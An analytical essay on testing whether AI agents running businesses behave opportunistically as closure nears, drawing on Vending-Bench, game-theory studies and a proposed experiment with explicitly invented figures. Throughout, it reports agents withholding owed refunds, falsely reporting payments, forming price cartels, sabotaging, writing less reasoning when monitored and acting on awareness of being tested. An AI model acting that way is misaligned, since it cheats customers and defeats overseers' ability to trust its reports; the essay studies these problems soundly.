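The best-known reports of misconduct by AI-run businesses come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. Chen and colleagues report that the business in the second version starts with $500 and runs for 365 days. Andon Labs has described agents that broke agreements and withheld refunds.

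If the business owed the refund and the agent knew it, keeping the money was opportunism. To judge whether the end date caused it, we have to compare the agent's refusal rate near the end with its earlier rate. An agent that refuses 10 of every 100 refunds it owes all year shows no horizon effect, like the repair chain that pads every bill. If it refuses 2 of every 100 until the last month and then 10, the extra 8 could be a response to the ending. A description of a single refused refund isn't enough to tell these agents apart.

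The last-period argument can also predict misconduct throughout the year. Unlike the buyers in Rasmusen's model, a simulated customer who is refused a refund may go on buying as before, in which case the agent loses nothing by refusing refunds from the first day. Simulated suppliers can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent that learns early in the year that empty promises work has no reason to wait until the end to make them.

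Some agents have excused their conduct on the grounds that the customers were simulated. The excuse has some merit, because opportunism requires the agent to expect that someone will bear a loss, and an agent that correctly believes it is in a simulation expects no such loss. Its behaviour would then be a poor guide to how it would treat real people. But an agent could wrongly reach the same conclusion in a real shop, where customers would lose real money. An agent could also give this excuse as easily on day 1 as on day 365, so the excuse does not by itself suggest that the ending affected its behaviour.

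### Games with a known last round

Simple games provide much cleaner evidence about end dates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a prisoner's dilemma whose instructions state that it has ten rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

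Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more in that round, so by the last-period argument a player who only wants points should defect in round 10. The models responded to this in very different ways:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

The cooperation rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round 9, then fell to zero in round 10. In earlier experiments with people, cooperation in the last round typically settled between 10 and 20 per cent.

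Reverse causation and selection cannot explain Gemini's drop, because every match lasts ten rounds however well the players do, and nobody leaves early. The market also stays the same between rounds 9 and 10. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning changed too, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". This is the clearest horizon effect anyone has measured in AI agents.

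Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in round 10 is not evidence of opportunism, although Affonso calls models like it "strategic exploiters". A player who defects breaks no rule, conceals nothing and has made no promise, and the other player also knows which round is the last. A principal who had sent the agent to win as many points as possible would want it to defect in round 10, since cooperating would give up 2 points against an opponent who cooperates and 1 against one who defects. By the standard of a faithful manager, the switch is closer to wind-down. It would be different if the agent had promised to cooperate in the last round in return for something, or if cooperating meant sending goods that the other side had already paid for.

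The Claude result also has more than one possible explanation. Opus 4.6 may value fairness enough to cooperate when nobody can punish it, and it cites fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso accepts that it may instead simply not tend to reason backwards from the final round. The fall from about 99 to 57 per cent may not be a response to the ending either, because some opponents in the study always defect, and a player that gradually stops cooperating with them would show a decline in a game of any length.

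Points in a game are weak evidence of whether an agent would pay refunds when closing a business, so these figures give only a weak reason to choose Opus over Gemini as the manager. An agent could defect in every game and still pay every debt, because it sees defecting as just a move in a game but feels obliged to pay what it owes.

### When researchers change the stated ending

A few studies vary what players are told about when the game will end, a comparison the business simulations lack. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, copied an experiment on people in which some games lasted a fixed number of rounds and others ended at random. A game with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average (1/(1 − 0.75) = 4), so the researchers could compare it with a game of exactly four rounds. People cooperated 38 per cent of the time in the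 random version and 21 per cent in the fixed one. Both versions had the same expected length, so the difference comes from knowing when the game would end.

Zheng and colleagues gave the same games to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adjusted less than people did as the situation changed. Newer models may respond more strongly to such changes.

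Teo (2026) found in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a horizon effect need not appear in the last round. The agents played a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Teo told some agents that the game had a fixed length and others that it would continue with a stated probability.

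The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. But when Teo told it that it had reached the last round, it almost always contributed its usual amount. Smaller models did not respond to the horizon. The large model seems to have reacted to the kind of game it was playing, without working out what the final round implied. An observer who looked only for a last-minute drop would have missed the effect, because it was spread over the whole game.

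All of Teo's models come from one older family, Qwen 2.5, and Teo suggests that models like Gemini 3 may have an ability these lack. The finding means that an observer of a closing business should examine the agent's conduct from the moment it learns there is an end date, not only in the final week.

Researchers can also misread the results if they overlook what the agents knew. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected this mistake in an earlier version of their paper. Their models played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could also send each other messages. The earlier version compared the models' cooperation with the prediction that both players defect throughout, which applies when everyone knows which round is the last. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the instructions never said so, and the models saw only the number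 of the current round.

Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15, but the players did not know when the game would end. They had no known last round to exploit, so their cooperation is no evidence of how they would behave when they knew they had nothing left to gain from it. Records from a real business are easy to misread in the same way, because the closing date may be in the owners' emails but not in anything the agent had access to.

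The correction also revealed that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In a business, a fault like this could look like neglect. Yan and colleagues avoid this confusion by recording separately when an agent fails to finish its weekly decision, in which case the company's existing policies continue. An investigator who finds that an agent stopped answering customers in the last week should rule out a technical failure before looking for a motive.

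### A real café that loses money

Andon Labs has also put an AI agent in charge of a real café in Stockholm, and the café has lost money. If the owners close it for that reason, that will be a case of reverse causation, because the poor results will have led to the closure rather than resulted from the prospect of it.

When a business is running out of money, it is also harder to tell when the horizon became short. Suppose a café has $20,000 left and loses $2,000 a month. An agent that keeps the accounts can work out that the money will last ten months, long before anyone announces a closure. If it then stops repairing the coffee machine, the cut could be a sensible response to a short future, or a false economy that drives customers away and makes the café close sooner. The agent's forecasts, if someone has kept them, might help to show which it was.

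No published study appears to have followed a real AI-run business that had been told it would close. The evidence so far comes from simulated companies, where no real customer is owed a refund, and from games, which usually don't include such obligations at all.

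## How to test an AI-run organization that is about to close

Unlike a retiring executive, an AI manager can be copied, together with its notes, emails and accounts. A researcher can then give each copy different news about the future. For the repair chain, such an experiment could measure how much care the same manager would have taken in the same months if it had expected to continue, the one score missing from the earlier breakdown.

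### Step 1: copy the business and change only the end date

Suppose researchers save the complete state of the chain on 1 June, including the AI manager's memory, the bank balance, the condition of the vans and every unfinished job. They start several hundred simulated copies from that state and randomly assign each copy one of two notices. Half the copies are told that the chain will close in six months and half that it will close in five years, but the notices are otherwise identical. Every copy then runs for the same six months, with the same customers making the same requests.

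Because the copies share a single past, the group with the short horizon can't have started out more careless or already been declining faster. If the chain was losing customers in May, both groups start with that loss, so selection and reverse causation cannot explain a difference between them. Studies of people come close to this only when something like a lottery sets the end dates, and even then the two groups contain different people.

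Andon Labs has already built much of what the test needs. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, co-founder Petersson (2026) describes how the team keeps the history of a real AI-run business up to a chosen moment, clones the business and continues it in simulation. They tried this with a radio station whose AI presenter had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. They gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. A closure test would instead keep the model the same and change the date.

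Both groups need a notice, because an agent might react to any unusual message from the owners. The experiment on people that Zheng and colleagues copied includes a similar check on wording. It described the same game as lasting exactly one round or as having zero chance of a further round, and people cooperated 10 and 9 per cent of the time respectively. When the expected length was two rounds, people cooperated 10 per cent of the time if the length was fixed and 27 per cent if it was random, so the wording alone probably did not cause that gap.

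The researchers also have to make sure that the agent still has the closing date when it makes its decisions. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues start a new conversation for each weekly decision and give the agent only its own notes and a factual briefing. With this setup, an agent could lose a notice that arrived once by email. Repeating the date in every briefing prevents that, and the researchers can check that it worked by asking a few spare copies of the agent when the chain will close.

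### Step 2: sort the decisions into investments and duties

Before running any copy, the researchers sort the decisions they plan to measure into investments and duties. The right amount to invest falls as the time left gets shorter, but duties such as owed refunds, safety checks and truthful accounts apply equally however much time is left. If a decision is hard to classify, the researchers can ask whether a faithful manager would choose differently with six months left than with five years left.

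The headings in a set of accounts are too broad for this, because most of them cover both:

| Heading | Investment | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Goodwill refund to a customer who changed their mind | Refund the chain promised for a failed repair |
| Vans | New gearbox | Working brakes |
| Training | Course in faster diagnosis | Renewing a certificate that the law requires for gas work |
| Reports | Survey of next year's demand | Telling the owners what the chain owes |

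The people sorting the decisions should finish before they see any results, because afterwards they would be tempted to call every unpopular cut a breach of duty. Two people could sort the same 200 decisions independently. If they disagree about 20, the researchers can report those 20 separately.

The best measure of whether the chain meets its duties is the share of them it fails to meet. Suppose one group of copies owes 100 refunds and refuses 2, while another has older vans and more failed repairs, so it owes 150 and refuses 3. The second group refuses 50 per cent more refunds, but both groups refuse 2 per cent of what they owe. Testers can avoid this problem by inserting the same refund requests into every copy.

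### Step 3: compare each kind with its own standard

The payback rule and the earlier maintenance model set the standard for investments. With that model's figures, the best total upkeep over the last six months is about 25 per cent of normal. An agent that cuts upkeep to that level is winding down correctly. One that cuts it to 5 per cent is cutting too much, perhaps through a miscalculation, and one that keeps it at 90 per cent is wasting the owners' money.

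Researchers don't need this calculation to test whether the organization meets its duties, such as paying the refunds it owes. If the copies with six months left refuse more of the refunds they owe than the copies with five years left, the increase is evidence of opportunism, as long as staffing and cash are equal. Otherwise, staff departures or a shortage of money could be an innocent cause. The researchers can rule this out by having the same technicians leave on the same days in every copy and giving every copy enough cash to pay.

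Testers should set these conditions in advance rather than select copies that happened to finish with similar cash. Suppose the agent in some short-horizon copies sells the vans cheaply to a sister company, then refuses refunds because the money has run out. If testers compared only copies that finished with equal cash, they would exclude these runs and miss the misconduct.

### Step 4: separate the system's future from the firm's

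An AI system can be replaced while the business carries on, as happened at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. According to Petersson, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 there and the company replaced it with GPT-5.5. Results then improved modestly, but the two systems faced different conditions because Gemini had been in charge during the publicity around the café's launch. Gemini's poor record also helped cause its replacement, which is another case of reverse causation.

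Researchers can use copies of the AI manager to vary the chain's closure and the manager's replacement independently. Half of the copies learn that the chain will close in six months. Half of those copies, and half of the rest, learn that another AI system will take over the manager's work in six months. Where only the chain closes, the owners say that they will move the manager to another of their businesses. A faithful manager's investments should depend on the chain's closing date but not on its own replacement, and neither should affect how it carries out its duties.

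### Reading the results

Suppose each group contains 111 copies, and each copy receives 20 requests for refunds that the chain owes, or 2,220 requests per group. These results are invented:

| | Neither ends | Only the AI system goes | Only the chain closes | Both end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep in the faithful plan (normal = 100) | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Actual upkeep | 97 | 84 | 27 | 26 |
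| Refunds wrongly refused | 44 (2.0%) | 49 (2.2%) | 91 (4.1%) | 93 (4.2%) |
| Refused refunds that the system reported as paid | 4 | 5 | 38 | 41 |
| Safety checks skipped | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

When only the chain is closing, upkeep is 70 points lower than when neither ends. The faithful plan cuts upkeep by 75 points in the same case, so wind-down explains the whole cut, even though it would look alarming in the accounts.

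The smaller fall, from 97 to 84, is more suspicious. The chain carries on in that group, so the upkeep would still have been useful under the next manager. If upkeep varies between copies with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. The system may have left decisions about some large jobs to its successor, so the researchers can check its handover notes. If they find no postponed work there, neglect is more likely.

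Wrongful refusals doubled when the chain was closing, and replacing the AI system as well made almost no difference. The manager seems to have responded to the closure rather than to its own replacement, perhaps because customers would soon be unable to complain or take their business elsewhere. When only the chain was closing, there were 47 more refusals and 34 more false reports of payment than when neither was ending. A mistake about what the chain owed would not explain the false reports. The 44 refusals in the first column were also wrong, but no approaching end caused them.

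Safety checks stayed the same throughout. On these figures, owners planning a closure would have good reason to have someone else handle refunds, but no new reason to take safety checks away from the system.

### How many copies the test needs

Wrongful refusals are rare, so a small test will often miss even a doubling. To detect a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, each group needs about 1,140 independent decisions. That figure allows a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5 per cent significance) and gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80 per cent power). It comes from a standard formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 represent those two choices:

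n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

With that many decisions, the researchers should expect about 23 refusals in one group and 46 in the other. Smaller effects take many more decisions to detect. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would take about 3,800 per group.

Decisions within one run are not independent. If an agent writes in its notes in the second week that small refunds are not worth paying, that note may affect every later request. The within-run correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if decisions in the same run are no more alike than decisions in different runs, and 1 if all decisions in the same run are identical. With 20 decisions per run and a correlation of 0.05, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,220 decisions, or 111 runs, and the four-group version needs 444 runs.

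Even with 100 decisions per run, each group would need 68 runs, and its number of decisions would triple to about 6,800. If the correlation between decisions in the same run were higher, at 0.5, each group would need about 600 runs of 20 decisions. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so the researchers should estimate it from a small pilot.

The radio experiment's 25 trials per model were enough to distinguish a rate of 0 per cent from one of 90 per cent, but would be too few here. An agent that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of refunds has a 36 per cent chance of refusing none in 25 attempts. Copies of a single saved state also share anything unusual about the chain that day. It would be better to save the chain on 37 different days and start three copies for each group from each saved state.

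### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and current agents often do suspect this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on its testing of new models. In 96 per cent of episodes in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the research paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

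A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the company's safety tests, comes closer to measuring action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Awareness had shaped such a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or by how much.

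Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that suspects it is in a test may behave well for that reason, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. They asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time and the weakest 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers directly altered models' awareness of tests. The effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models in both size and direction.

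Suppose 96 per cent of the copies of the repair chain's manager suspect a test, and those copies behave perfectly because of it. If the misconduct rate among the other copies rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the overall rate would rise from 0.08 to 0.16 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 29,000 independent decisions per group, so a test of normal size that found no increase would be weak evidence of honesty.

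Suspicion can also cause a false alarm. Suppose suspicious copies refuse 5 per cent of refunds and the rest refuse 1 per cent, whatever the closing date. If the six-month notice seems odd and makes 75 per cent of its recipients suspicious, while the five-year notice makes only 25 per cent suspicious, the refusal rate would be 4 per cent under the six-month notice and 2 per cent under the five-year notice. The researchers would mistake the effect of an implausible notice for a horizon effect.

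It helps to know whether an agent's suspicion comes from the task or from the test environment, a distinction that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes. If real closure notices make an agent just as suspicious as simulated ones, the test still represents real closures reasonably well. Clues that exist only in the test, such as customers who all write in the same style, spoil it.

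Copying a real business removes many of those clues. Petersson reports much less apparent awareness of the simulation in such copies, especially in the first few turns, which is a reason to include some very short runs. In these, each copy would receive its notice and then immediately a refund request. Each run would supply one decision, so 1,140 runs per group would be enough. Short runs would miss misconduct that develops over months, so a good study would also include long ones.

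The researchers should also report how much suspicion of being tested they found in each group. They cannot rely on what the agent writes, because Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Other objections to the test

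Behaviour towards simulated customers may not carry over to real ones, even if the agent does not suspect that they are simulated. To check, the researchers can start copies from the chain's state in March, without any closure notice, and see whether they treat March's customers as the live system did. If the live system refused 2 per cent of the refunds it owed and the copies refuse 9 per cent, the simulation does not reproduce live behaviour well. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the copies also predict behaviour in a real closure.

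False closure notices could do lasting damage if they teach AI systems to doubt real ones. An AI manager that doubts a real notice may keep booking courses that will never pay off, or fail to set money aside for warranties. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the notice only to copies and keeping those runs out of the live system's memory and later models' training data. They can also avoid false notices altogether. In a simulation, they can make the notice true by letting the chain trade until the stated date, although running the five-year copies to the end would cost far more. Owners who plan to close 40 real shops over two years could draw lots for the order. Every notice would then be true, and the shops with early and late dates would be comparable.

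Reading a model's written reasoning seems like a quicker way to find its motive. In a passage that Petersson shows, Claude Opus 4.6 has promised a simulated customer a $3.50 refund and considers paying it, falsely telling her it has paid, or ignoring her emails. It reasons that every dollar counts and that replying takes time. It also plans to look for cheaper suppliers and grow the business, so nothing in the passage suggests that an approaching end influenced it.

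But agents do not always write down so much of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of it when they knew they were being monitored. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems of about 6 minutes. A system that can do this could easily weigh up a refund without writing anything down.

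What an agent tells people about its work can be even less reliable. In cases where a model was continuing sabotage that it had already reasoned about, AISI compared the model's reasoning with what it told users. The two did not match in 65 per cent of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models, and AISI does not know why.

Researchers can use the copied-state test to show that the ending changed the agent's conduct without reading its reasoning. To find out why, they can change one possible reason at a time. For example, in half of the closing copies, an independent insurer could take over customers' claims after the closing date and recover the cost from the owners. If refusals in those copies fall back to 2 per cent, the manager had probably been relying on customers having nobody to complain to.

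A last objection is that the instructions may be to blame. Vending-Bench scores an agent on its money balance after 365 days, so every refund it withholds raises its score. If the owners of the repair chain tell their manager to maximize final cash, they share responsibility for the refunds it withholds, though the instruction does not excuse a manager that knowingly keeps customers' money. The researchers can measure how much the instruction matters by telling some copies of the manager to maximize cash in the bank and others to maximize cash after paying everything the chain owes. If refusals rise only with the first wording, the owners can solve much of the problem by changing the instruction.

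### Checks that need only the firm's records

A lender, regulator or consumer group usually cannot copy the chain's AI manager, but it can ask that the manager file a closure plan with an auditor before any cuts begin. The plan should list each type of spending, its payback time and the last date on which it is worth buying. It should also state what the chain owes, how much it has set aside for those debts, and when the manager received news of the closure. Suppose the plan ends gearbox repairs in September and sets aside $30,000 for warranty claims. If the repairs stop on time but the fund holds only $4,000 by October, after paying $6,000 in claims, the manager has to explain where the other $20,000 went.

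If only some of the chain's shops are closing, the others show roughly what would have happened at the closing shops anyway. For example, if late refunds rise from 3 to 8 per cent at the closing shops and from 3 to 5 per cent elsewhere, a problem affecting the whole chain probably explains 2 of the 5 points, leaving 3 unexplained. The comparison is strongest when the shops were chosen for reasons unrelated to performance, such as whose leases run out first. If the same AI system manages all the shops, a difference between managers can't explain the gap. Nearby shops make poor comparisons because customers and technicians may move there from the closing ones.

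The auditor should also check dealings with related parties. An AI manager has no relatives to favour, but the company that operates it may own other businesses. The auditor can list every sale, payment and cancelled debt that involved the owners, the operator or companies they control, and compare the terms with those that strangers received. If strangers paid about $9,000 for similar vans and the operator's delivery company paid $4,000, the chain lost about $5,000 on each. The insolvency rules on preferences and undervalued transfers are a good guide to which transactions to examine. But ownership records may not reveal every relationship. Petersson reports that competing agents in Vending-Bench frequently formed price cartels, so the auditor should also examine repeated deals with another firm's agent.

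Some of the harm appears only after closing day, when the records stop. At the Stockholm café, GPT was asked to justify the opening hours. It concluded that they were the best possible because the café had no sales at other times, although the café had never been open then. An investigator could easily make the same mistake by treating a lack of complaints after a repair chain closes as evidence that it did no harm, when nobody is there to take complaints.

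An investigator therefore has to contact the customers. They could take a random sample of people who were due refunds in the chain's last three months, and a similar sample from the same months a year earlier, and ask each person six months later whether the money had arrived. About 210 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in unpaid refunds from 2 to 8 per cent. Detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent would take about 1,140 in each group, which is probably more customers due refunds than a small chain has. The investigator also needs the customer list, the warranty records and the AI manager's logs, so the closure plan should name someone outside the chain to keep them and set aside money for this.
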